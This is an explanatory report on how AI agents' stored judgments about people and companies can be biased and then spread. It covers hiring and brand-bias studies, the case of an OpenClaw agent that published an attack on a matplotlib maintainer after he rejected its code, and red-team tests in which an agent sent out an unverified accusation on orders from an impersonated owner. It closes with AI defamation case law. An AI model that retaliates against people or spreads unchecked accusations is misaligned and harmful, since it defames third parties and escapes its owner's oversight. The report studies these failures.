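The direction of bias can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

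The two versions of the résumé also differed in wording, with terms such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior recruiter. Changing only the wording changed the estimate in every case. The models' written recommendations also described women as warmer and less forceful, mostly echoing the résumés' wording. If an agent stored such a recommendation instead of the résumé, it would later have the adjectives but not the work history that might contradict them.

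Age has received less attention than race and gender, and the results are less encouraging. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. Post-training made the models better at matching people's skills to the job, but also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, a shift found in eight of the ten models.

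Models may also judge disabled people unfairly. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, 2026) reports that alignment training changed models' internal representation of disability more negatively than those of the other two marginalised groups in the study, and links this to how rarely disability appears in the training data.

Bone and colleagues also counted the applicants whom every model rejected. Post-training raised their share from 5.6% to 17.3%, and the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Much of the agreement probably reflects better selection, since the models increasingly identified the same strong candidates. But when every model rejects an applicant, no employer is left to discover a mistake. The models made these decisions separately, and agents that passed judgments to one another could agree even more.

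Human reviewers may not catch the errors. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that had racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Companies the model has heard of

The most consistent finding about companies is that a familiar name helps. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, reviews and ingredients. Nine of the brands were invented, and the models chose the real one in all 670 valid trials.

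This preference was easy to overcome. In head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand won half the time once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. Across all conditions, brand accounted for 1.2% of the variation in rankings, while ratings, prices and reviews accounted for 82.4%. Claude Sonnet was harder to sway than GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 3 Flash. Chu and Hou conclude that a brand name works as a tiebreaker. This still puts a new supplier at a serious disadvantage, because an agent with no ratings or past orders to compare has little to go on except the name.

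Invented evidence, such as a made-up clinical trial, also won the recommendation for an unknown brand 73.3% of the time when the products were otherwise identical. An honest small company with no clinical trial to cite may therefore lose to both the famous brand and a dishonest rival.

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar) real shopping questions from Italy about insurance, travel, sport, fashion and beauty. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people search for it on Google. The most popular fifth of the 1,176 brands appeared in answers 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Web search didn't reduce the effect. Each tenfold increase in a brand's popularity added 0.87 mentions per 100 answers without web search and 0.89 with it.

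Popular brands might rank higher because their products are better or sold in more places. To separate the effect of the name from that of the product, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. That page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one. Even under a less popular real brand that didn't make the product, it ranked 0.19 places higher than under the invented brand. The difference between better-known and less-known real brands was not statistically significant, so whether the name was real seemed to matter more in this experiment than how famous it was. Rewriting the page in a clearer or more authoritative style, without adding facts, improved its rank by only about 0.02 places.

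Popularity had slightly less influence when the question included a short description of the buyer's budget and circumstances, although the reduction was significant for only two of the three buyer descriptions. An owner might therefore give a small carrier a better chance by asking for "the cheapest carrier that can take 400 kg on Thursday" than by asking for "a good carrier".

The models in Monaco's study left out lesser-known brands but did not criticise them. In an earlier study, however, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024), models including GPT-4o tended to associate local brands with negative descriptions. This tendency persisted when the phrases "global brand" and "local brand" replaced the brand names, so it applied to the category as well as to particular names.

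The evidence on whether models favour large companies is more mixed. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports that models favour companies with a lot of media exposure. In *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025), GPT-4.1 rated companies of all sizes almost equally. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of restaurant recommendations, cites a study in which a language model favoured popular items less than a conventional recommendation system did. Replacing an agent with older software may therefore not be fairer to small firms.

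A model's judgment of a company can also depend on where the company is based and whether it developed the model. Monaco and colleagues cite an audit in which models from the US, Europe and China leaned towards brands from their own regions, though stating the user's location could change the rankings. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models favour their own developers. Three Claude models gave a lower probability that an AI bubble would burst when the question mentioned investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude. GPT-5.5 showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic about investing in Google.

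No agent in these company studies had a bad experience with a supplier and then wrote a note about it. The studies make it plausible that an agent would judge Corvane more harshly than a famous carrier, but they don't show that this happens.

### Why small firms suffer from thin records

Small firms would have another problem even if models had no preference for famous names. Suppose 20 small carriers are each late 10% of the time and the workshop uses each of them once. On average, two will have a record of 100% late deliveries and 18 will have a perfect one. A large carrier with the same reliability and 40 past orders will almost never have been late for even half of them. The best and worst records in the agent's memory will therefore tend to belong to firms the workshop has hardly used.

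A careful agent would make up for a short record by combining it with what it expects of similar firms. One standard way to do this is:

estimate = (n × r + k × e) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of past orders, r is the share that arrived on time, e is the expected on-time rate for firms of this kind, and k is the number of orders that expectation counts as. Suppose k is 10, and the agent expects 95% from a famous carrier and 70% from Corvane, a small one. Each makes one delivery, and both are late. The estimate falls to 86% for the famous carrier and 64% for Corvane. An agent that required at least 70% would keep the famous carrier and drop Corvane, even though they performed identically.

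An agent's initial expectation can decide whether a firm with a short record keeps getting work. After 40 orders with 90% on time, the estimates would be 91% and 86%, so the initial expectation would make little difference. But Corvane won't reach 40 orders, because the agent has stopped booking it. If the agent had expected 90% from Corvane, one late delivery would have lowered the estimate only to 82%, and Corvane would have kept the workshop's business.

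The agent's expectation may also be based on little evidence. Zatuchin (2026) notes in *How Large Language Models Source Brand Reputation Across Languages and Markets* that when a model uses web search to answer a question about a company, the sources it retrieves determine the answer. A famous carrier has thousands of reviews and news articles. For Corvane, a search might return only the company's website and one angry post, and the agent could treat that post as the company's reputation.

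### What fairness to a company could mean

Discrimination law commonly protects characteristics like race, sex, age and disability, but it doesn't protect a haulage company for being small. Businesses choose suppliers for many reasons, and customers have good grounds for preferring established firms, which often have better quality control and are easier to hold to a guarantee. An agent works for its owner, and it would serve the workshop badly if it gave every carrier an equal share of the orders.

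A more modest standard is to require the same evidence for the same judgment. If one late delivery isn't enough to call a famous carrier unreliable, it isn't enough to call Corvane unreliable either. The owner can still be strict or lenient, as long as the same rule applies to both. Monaco and colleagues use a similar criterion, "equal rank at equal content". Swapping names in an agent's records could test whether the agent follows the rule.

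To judge someone fairly, an agent should also give them a chance to reply, at least before it stores an accusation, even though a fraudulent supplier would use that chance to lie. The agent needn't ask about every late parcel. But before storing that Mara Lind "mishandled" a delivery, it could wait for the explanation she promised, or at least record that it hasn't heard her side.

It is harder to say whether a company should suffer for being little known. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone judges an individual by the average of a group. Most people reject this for race even where the average is accurate, but few would object to a buyer who asks a new carrier for proof of insurance. The agent's preference is open to objection because it may have nothing to do with deliveries. The models in Monaco's study ranked the same page lower under an unfamiliar name, even though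 the name gave no information about the product.

A workable rule would let the agent treat a lack of information as uncertainty but never as a bad result. It could write "no deliveries on record" about a new carrier, ask for references and try it with a small order. It shouldn't write "unproven", which sounds like a criticism and which another model could summarise as "risky". The owner would still take a risk by trying the carrier, and might reasonably decline to do so with an urgent or valuable load.

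For the smallest firms, there is almost no difference between judging the company and judging a person. If Corvane were one man with one lorry, trading under his own name, "unreliable" would be a judgment about him. A model might also be biased by his name, as the hiring models were by applicants' names. The agent's owner would miss this if they checked for bias only when the agent screened job applicants, because it would have recorded the man as a supplier.

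## How a stored judgment spreads and becomes a public accusation

As long as "Corvane Freight is unreliable" stays in the workshop's memory, Corvane can lose only one customer over it. The damage grows if the agent publishes the judgment or passes it to other agents. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Agents can also share judgments less visibly, through a common memory or private messages, which can make one complaint look like several.

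### A rejected code change

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for Python with about 130 million downloads a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of his four posts about the case, explains that the project's volunteers were struggling with a surge of poor AI-generated code and had begun requiring every new contribution to involve a human who understood the change. When an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change, Shambaugh closed the proposal as a matter of routine.

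The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the agent had picked a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had prepared the task for beginners, and says describing and testing it took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted it from a human either.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, messaging accounts and memory files. After the rejection, it looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him and published a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent correctly wrote that he had closed the request because it came from an AI agent, but also claimed that he felt threatened, was insecure and wanted to protect "his little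 fiefdom". It had no evidence for these motives, and Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as facts.

In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". Such a list resembles what the reflection step in some memory systems produces. An agent that stored these conclusions might attack the next maintainer too. The agent later apologised, but the accusation stayed online.

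| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 February, evening | The agent starts 59 hours of continuous activity. |
| Wednesday 11 February | About eight hours in, it publishes the accusation. |
| By Thursday 12 February | Shambaugh publishes his first account. |
| Friday 13 February | The 59 hours end in the morning, by which time the agent has apologised. In the afternoon, the news site Ars Technica publishes an article with invented quotations from Shambaugh, then withdraws it. |
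| Sunday 15 February | Ars Technica's editor apologises. |
| About 17 February | The agent's owner comes forward anonymously. |

### What the owner said

The owner called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to the statement Shambaugh reproduces, the owner told the agent to find and fix bugs, and to blog frequently about its work and its dealings with other developers. So the agent already had a blog when Shambaugh rejected its code. It also had little supervision. The owner mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and says they didn't read the accusation before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it to act more professionally. They didn't explain why they kept it running for another six days.

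OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md that describes their personality. In the version the owner published, the agent is a "scientific programming God" with instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also not to be an "asshole". The file also states that files like it are the agent's memory and that the agent is welcome to rewrite it. The owner doesn't know when the line about standing down appeared, so either the owner or the agent may have written it. If the file is genuine, persistent memory probably influenced how the agent treated Shambaugh, even though that memory contained nothing about him.

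Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the accusation without its owner's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. He points to the activity at regular intervals day and night, and to how quickly the research and long posts appeared. The owner's writing also differs from the agent's, including in the type of apostrophe.

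However, the owner is anonymous, could have made up the file and was able to send the agent instructions throughout the 59 hours. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral, which suggests a possible profit motive, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical than Shambaugh and says there is no way of knowing whether the agent acted alone. The 59 hours are good evidence against a human doing all the work by hand, but weaker evidence against the owner sending one short instruction and letting the agent do the rest.

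If the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely is right, an agent can turn a minor dispute with a stranger into a public accusation within hours, without anyone asking it to. The available logs cover the agent's actions on GitHub, the site where developers share and review code, but not its memory files or its owner's messages, so outsiders can't tell whether it had stored an opinion of Shambaugh before it wrote the post. The published post could itself work like an entry in memory, because this agent or any other with web access could read it later.

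### Invented quotations

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post. He also worried that if an employer asked a chatbot to review his next job application, it might find the post and report that he was prejudiced. There is no sign that this has happened, but within days another AI system had added false information about him to the public record.

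Ars Technica's article about the dispute attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content could become part of a "persistent public record". 404 Media reports that Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, told readers on Bluesky that he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog for direct quotation. But Shambaugh, whose site blocks AI tools, had guessed that the chatbot couldn't open the page and made up plausible quotations.

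In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), the editor-in-chief called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and apologised. The publication later dismissed Edwards, according to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*. The quotations reached the public through a journalist's mistake, with no persistent memory involved, and they didn't accuse Shambaugh of anything. But an agent that researched him that Friday afternoon could have found invented motives on one website and invented quotations on a much more trusted one.

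Shambaugh sees the newspaper's response as an example of accountability working. Readers knew whom to blame, and the people responsible admitted the error. But the owner of MJ Rathbun remained anonymous, and the agent's apology didn't remove its accusation. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared to respond because he recognised the author as an AI agent, understood how such agents work and could spend hours on a reply the same day. If agents passed around an accusation against Mara Lind in private messages, she would have a harder time replying because she wouldn't know about it.

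### Agents that warn each other

In tests, agents built on the same software have spread judgments of people. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in OpenClaw agents with persistent memory, email and a shared chat server. In a follow-up test, a researcher posed as one agent's owner, described an invented emergency involving a named person, and told the agent to warn as many people as possible. The agent emailed everyone on its mailing list and some other people. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but its account was suspended. The agent was following an order rather than acting on its own initiative, but it spread a serious accusation without checking it.

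In another case, an agent gave a warning without being asked. A researcher had separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed. When both later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug told Mira that the researcher was trying to manipulate them, and Mira decided to refuse such requests in future. The warning was useful because the researcher was in fact testing their defences. A customer would also want its agent to hear about a dealer who sends false invoices. But Mira changed its policy towards a named person on Doug's word, and a mistaken warning could have spread the same way.

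Two agents can also mistake each other's agreement for independent evidence. The agents Doug and Mira received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account. Both dismissed it after receiving a message from that account that all was well, and each treated the other's verdict as support for its own. They were right, but if an impostor had controlled the account, both would have been wrong because they had both relied on it.

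### One complaint counted four times

Suppose an agent at another furniture maker is considering Corvane and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is careless. The agent then reads a complaint that is three times as likely to appear if Corvane is careless as if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × 3

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or a 25% chance, so the complaint justifies more caution, but Corvane is still probably innocent.

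Now suppose that four agents have read the same complaint in a shared memory and each repeats it. If the furniture maker's agent counts the four messages as separate complaints, it multiplies the odds by 3 four times:

| Complaints counted | Odds that Corvane is careless | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

If four customers had each had an unrelated bad delivery, 90% would be correct. Here the right answer is still 25%, because all four messages come from one delivery. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it.

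Many real complaints are neither copies nor fully independent. Four customers may each have had a late delivery, but all in the same snowstorm. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for how many independent reports a group of k related ones is worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the reports' errors, from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies. Four reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent reports. The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so it is only a rough guide for complaints about a carrier.

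### Whether models notice the copies

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested how readily language models accept repeated lies about invented people. Gemini Pro accepted 76% of 80 lies when given three identical reports of each, and all 80 when the three reports were worded differently. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% with identical reports but only 34% with different wordings. The models accepted true and false claims about these people at nearly the same rate because they had little information besides the reports, and they would have just as little about Lind.

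The researchers also added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one story. With ten identical copies, the note cut Gemini Flash's acceptance rate to 20%, but with three the rate was still 79%. When the reports were worded differently, the rate was 97% despite the note. This is a particular problem for agents that summarise what they read, because they would reword a single complaint each time they passed it on.

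One remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once, which can help when a source's reports are copies but hurt when they are independent. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on 2,976 artificial problems, each with two sources that made three reports apiece, and measured how far the models' answers were from the correct probability. When a source's reports were effectively copies, the instruction brought Claude Haiku 5.5 closer to the correct answer. When the reports contained independent errors, it moved Haiku further away. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly and also did worse in that case, because it made them discard useful evidence. An agent with the same instruction might ignore three customers' separate complaints because they were all posted on the same review site.

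A model therefore needs to know how reports are related, but that may not be enough. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models could recognise that several medical publications came from the same clinical trial and still give them too much weight. It tested recognition and weighing in separate sessions, so the models may not have been considering the relationship when they weighed the evidence.

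Adding more agents doesn't reliably help either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of true fragments that suggested a false rumour. The group accepted the rumour more than half the time, whether it decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge that could see the original material. The paper suggests recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. For Corvane, such a record would show that four notes trace back to one delivery on 5 March.

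### Does a bias pass through shared memory?

Agents that share a memory might also pick up each other's biases. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested this with a bias towards long answers. An agent wrote four answers to each question, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which to store. A second agent then answered new questions with access to the stored answers. Liu measured how far its results differed from those of the same agent with an unbiased memory.

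With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the oldest of three models, the difference was 13.18. The paper defines the evaluator's scores as running from 0 to 1, so the difference couldn't exceed 1, and it is hard to tell how large the effect was. When a model merged and summarised the answers before storing them, the difference fell to 2.03. Summarising removed most of the bias here, though it can also turn an event into an opinion, as it did with Corvane's late delivery.

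The two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no effect, though Liu tested Claude only once. Liu also tested a preference for answers that cite authorities. The abstract reports a difference of 11.45 for this preference, but that number comes from a single exploratory run, and the difference was zero in all 15 controlled runs.

The study has one author, and its comparison of the two DeepSeek models used only six test questions, repeated three times. The study is weak evidence that biases spread through memory, and somewhat better evidence that newer models don't automatically copy the style of what they read. But newer models might still repeat "Corvane is unreliable", because a claim about a carrier is more useful for a model's task than the length of an old answer.

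### Gossip in simulated societies

Most experiments on gossip among agents test whether it helps them cooperate, and it often does. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), 20 agents kept written opinions of each other, such as "James is too self-centered", with scores from −1 to 1. These are stored judgments, but about other agents in the simulation rather than real people or companies. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They cooperated 93% of the time with both stored reputations and gossip, 90% with stored reputations alone, 46% with gossip alone, and 9% with neither.

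So an agent's own record of its partners mattered much more than what others told it. In another scenario, which involved a voluntary energy-saving programme, about 90% of the gossip was positive. But the simulation's rules favoured criticism, because an agent that heard gossip could drop an existing partner but couldn't take on one it had never met. A carrier in Corvane's position could therefore lose customers through gossip but not gain any.

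Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied agents that never meet the same partner twice. In each round, one agent chooses whether to pay a cost, c, to give another a larger benefit, b. The recipient then tells the whole group what happened. Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can make helping worthwhile even for selfish agents if

γ ≥ c / b

where γ is how much an agent values the next round compared with the present one. If helping costs 1 and is worth 2 to the recipient, for example, γ must be at least 0.5. The proof shows that cooperation can last, but a group in which nobody ever helps is also stable. In the experiments, four reasoning models never helped anyone without gossip, and helped in 69% to 100% of rounds with it.

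The researchers then added two attackers that praised each other, spread false criticism of the rest and never helped. With most models, the honest agents compared the gossip with their own experience, discounted what didn't fit and still earned more than the attackers. This is encouraging for a company whose customers know it well, but an agent that has never used Corvane has no experience to compare with a false complaint.

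The agents in these games could also improve their reputations by behaving well in later rounds, and in Zhu's game every agent could read the public gossip. Corvane can't read what customers' agents tell each other, and it can improve its reputation through good deliveries only if someone books them. Zhu and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, real systems of this kind could spread defamation and unfairly exclude people, and they call for ways to check whether what agents share is true.

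## What courts have decided about false AI statements

If the workshop's agent told another customer that Corvane Freight falsifies its delivery records, Corvane might sue for defamation. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide to US law by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists what Corvane would have to prove. Someone must have communicated the statement to a third party, which lawyers call publication even if only one person receives it. The statement must be false, factual and about Corvane. Whoever is responsible for it must have been at fault, and it must have harmed Corvane's reputation.

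The fault requirement depends on who is suing. A private person or company generally has to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Corvane and Mara Lind would almost certainly count as private. In Canada, according to *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026), neither kind of plaintiff needs to prove that anyone was careless or meant to cause harm.

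Few cases about false AI statements have been filed so far. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh in Reason, counts the two lawsuits it covers as the eighth and ninth such claims filed in US courts. The cases in this table concern chatbots and AI summaries in search results, not an agent's persistent memory, so they apply to stored judgments only by analogy.

| Case | False statement alleged | Latest known stage |
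|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | A radio host faced a lawsuit for embezzlement. | OpenAI won in May 2025. |
| Battle v. Microsoft (Maryland) | An aerospace teacher went to prison for levying war against the US. | The court ordered arbitration in October 2024. |
| Starbuck v. Meta (Delaware) | An activist joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. | The parties settled in August 2025. |
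| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | The same activist committed sexual assaults and other crimes. | The judge let the case proceed in July 2026. |
| Keene v. Google (Illinois) | An author was serving a life sentence for murder. | Part of the case survived in September 2026, and Keene amended it in October. |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | The state's attorney general had sued a solar company. | The case returned to state court in January 2026. |
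| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | The companies ran a fraud scheme. | The court granted a preliminary injunction in May 2026. |

### Would a reader take it as fact?

Mark Walters hosts a radio show about gun rights. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, and ChatGPT wrote that Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI, and in January 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case, as Brown and Hummel (2024) report in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, OpenAI won without a trial.

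The court decided that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT's replies included warnings that it couldn't open the document and that the lawsuit was too recent for its training data. OpenAI's terms of use also warned of inaccurate output. The journalist had previously received what he called "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT, and he had the real complaint to check the summary against. Within about 90 minutes, he worked out that the accusation was untrue.

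Walters would have lost anyway. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court treated him as a public figure because he had joined the public debate and could answer false claims before a large audience. He hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, so he couldn't meet the harder test of actual malice. He also testified that he had suffered no actual damages.

James Keene's case concerns ordinary Google users, few of whom are as well prepared for a false statement as this journalist. They see AI Overviews, the summaries Google places among its search results. Keene is an author who once pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy, then earned a pardon by gathering evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. In 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" allegedly read that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The overviews cited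 Wikipedia, but the page didn't contain the claim. The error may have come from a mix-up between Keene and Hall, although the ruling didn't depend on its cause.

Judge Thomas Durkin's ruling, quoted at length in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), let Keene proceed on three of the four overviews he challenged. The fourth stated that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", which was much closer to the truth. Google relied on Walters, but Durkin found the situations "wholly distinct" because the journalist in Walters had asked a chatbot to write something for him and had several signs that its output was wrong. Someone who types a name into Google wants facts, and Google describes its search engine as a way to find reliable information. Google also argued that users could check the linked page. Durkin replied that a citation makes a statement look like a summary of verified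 facts, which gives readers less reason to check it.

### Do disclaimers help?

Google also argued that its overviews carry a notice that they "may include mistakes", so ordinary users wouldn't believe the answers conveyed facts. It made this argument to a federal judge in Illinois in a January 2026 brief, which Mealey's covered in *Google* (2026). Keene's lawyers said they had run test searches and seen no disclaimer. Durkin left that dispute for later, so his ruling doesn't settle whether a visible notice would have protected Google.

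It is reasonable to give disclaimers some weight. Most regular users of AI know that it makes things up, and companies would have less reason to warn users if warnings never counted in their favour. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers point out that growing public awareness of hallucinations could limit developers' liability, but they doubt courts will go that far while companies market AI as an accurate research assistant.

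However, the warnings in Walters were unusually specific. ChatGPT had told the journalist that it couldn't read the document he was asking about. A general notice under every answer doesn't help a reader tell which sentence is false, and Google can't easily present its overviews as useful answers while arguing that nobody should believe them. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), by two lawyers at White & Case, advises companies that disclaimers alone aren't enough.

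Disclaimers would probably offer even less protection when an agent makes the statement. If the workshop's agent emails another furniture maker about Corvane, the recipient sees a message from a business that has actually used the carrier. The developer's warning is in terms of use that only the workshop's owner accepted. An agent that reads "This summary may contain errors" above an accusation could also save only the accusation, and anyone it later sent the accusation to would not see the warning.

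### When an evaluation counts as an opinion

The AI cases mostly involve invented crimes and lawsuits, which are plainly claims of fact. A stored judgment is more likely to be a word such as "unreliable", and the older law on opinion is more useful for that kind of statement.

The leading US case on whether opinions can be defamatory is Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990). A newspaper columnist wrote that Michael Milkovich, a high-school wrestling coach, had lied under oath about a fight at a match. The newspaper argued that this was the columnist's opinion, but the Supreme Court decided that the US Constitution gives no separate protection to everything labelled an opinion. Writing "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that the writer knows facts showing that Jones lied, and it can hurt Jones as much as the bare accusation. The Constitution still protects statements that nobody could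 prove false, as well as exaggeration and insults that no reasonable reader would take literally.

Courts have often treated ratings as protected opinion. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled for the credit-rating agency Moody's, which had described the outlook for a Colorado school district's debt as "negative". The district couldn't point to a specific false fact that this description implied. In 2007, a federal judge in Seattle dismissed a lawsuit over the scores out of ten that the website Avvo gave to lawyers, because the scores depended on the site's own view of what mattered. The software company ZL Technologies lost a similar case against the research firm Gartner, which had ranked it as a "niche" supplier.

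A rating can lose this protection if it rests on false evidence. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, rated the Suzuki Samurai "not acceptable" after a driving test in which the car tipped onto two wheels. Suzuki alleged that the testers had changed the course until they got that result. In 2003, an appeals court decided that a jury should hear the claim, and the two sides settled the following year.

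The table shows how these rules apply to four statements the workshop's agent might send to another customer, assuming Corvane has made only the one delivery.

| Statement | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|
| "Corvane is unreliable." | Probably opinion, because people can disagree about how many late deliveries make a carrier unreliable |
| "Corvane is unreliable. Its only delivery to us was two days late." | Opinion with a true basis, which is the safest of the four |
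| "Corvane was late on four of its ten deliveries to us." | A false statement of fact |
| "I think Corvane falsifies its delivery records." | A statement of fact, despite "I think" |

The bare word "unreliable" is riskier than the second statement because a reader may assume the workshop has a long history of bad experiences with Corvane. If the agent gives the reason, the reader can see how weak it is and may reject the conclusion. In English law, the Defamation Act 2013 allows the defence of honest opinion only if the statement indicates what the opinion is based on. An agent that keeps the evaluation but loses the delivery record therefore leaves its owner with worse information and a weaker legal position.

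Courts also distinguish opinion from fact differently than Hindsight, the memory system that originally stored opinions separately. Hindsight's instructions relied heavily on phrases such as "I believe" to identify opinions, while a court would look at whether the rest of the sentence could be proved false. A confidence score of 0.70 wouldn't make "Corvane falsifies delivery records" an opinion either, although it might show that the agent's owner had reason to doubt the claim.

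"Mara Lind mishandled the 3 March delivery" is harder to classify. "Mishandled" is an evaluation, but the sentence also implies that Lind had a part in the delivery, which evidence could disprove. "Mara Lind lied about the delay" is close to what the columnist wrote about Milkovich. Storing it as "The owner says that Mara Lind lied" is more accurate but may not help much in court, because US law generally holds people responsible for repeating a defamatory claim even when they attribute it to someone else.

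Many US states recognise a privilege that gives some protection to statements made in good faith to someone with a shared interest, such as an employer's reference for a former employee. The privilege could cover a warning from the workshop to another business that is about to hire Corvane, if the owner believed it. It would be less likely to cover an agent that emails an accusation to its whole mailing list, as the one in *Agents of Chaos* did, because most of the recipients would have no need to know.

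### After the subject complains

A language model can't know that a statement is false in the sense the law requires. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Volokh's law blog, explains that the company's knowledge matters instead. In Walters, nobody had shown that anyone at OpenAI could have known the summary would probably be false. Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, is trying to meet this requirement by showing that he told Google about the problem and that Google did nothing.

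According to his complaint, Starbuck discovered in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but two months later she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The lawsuit is about 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced after both letters, between 14 August and 17 October. They include accusations of rape, abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist and shooting a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of them is true.

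In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage in Delaware, a plaintiff needs to show only that success is possible. Adams had not been given the letters, but it was possible that they identified the same false statements, and that the people responsible for the AI had read them and left the problem uncorrected. Starbuck will eventually have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google, rather than the company in general, acted with actual malice.

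Two of Starbuck's allegations rest on answers Google's AI gave him about itself. The answers supposedly included admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck couldn't call its AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on these two answers. That is a good objection, since a chatbot that invents an ex-wife could also invent a count of users. But Adams decided only that the answers could be accurate, and left open whether they were until both sides had gathered evidence.

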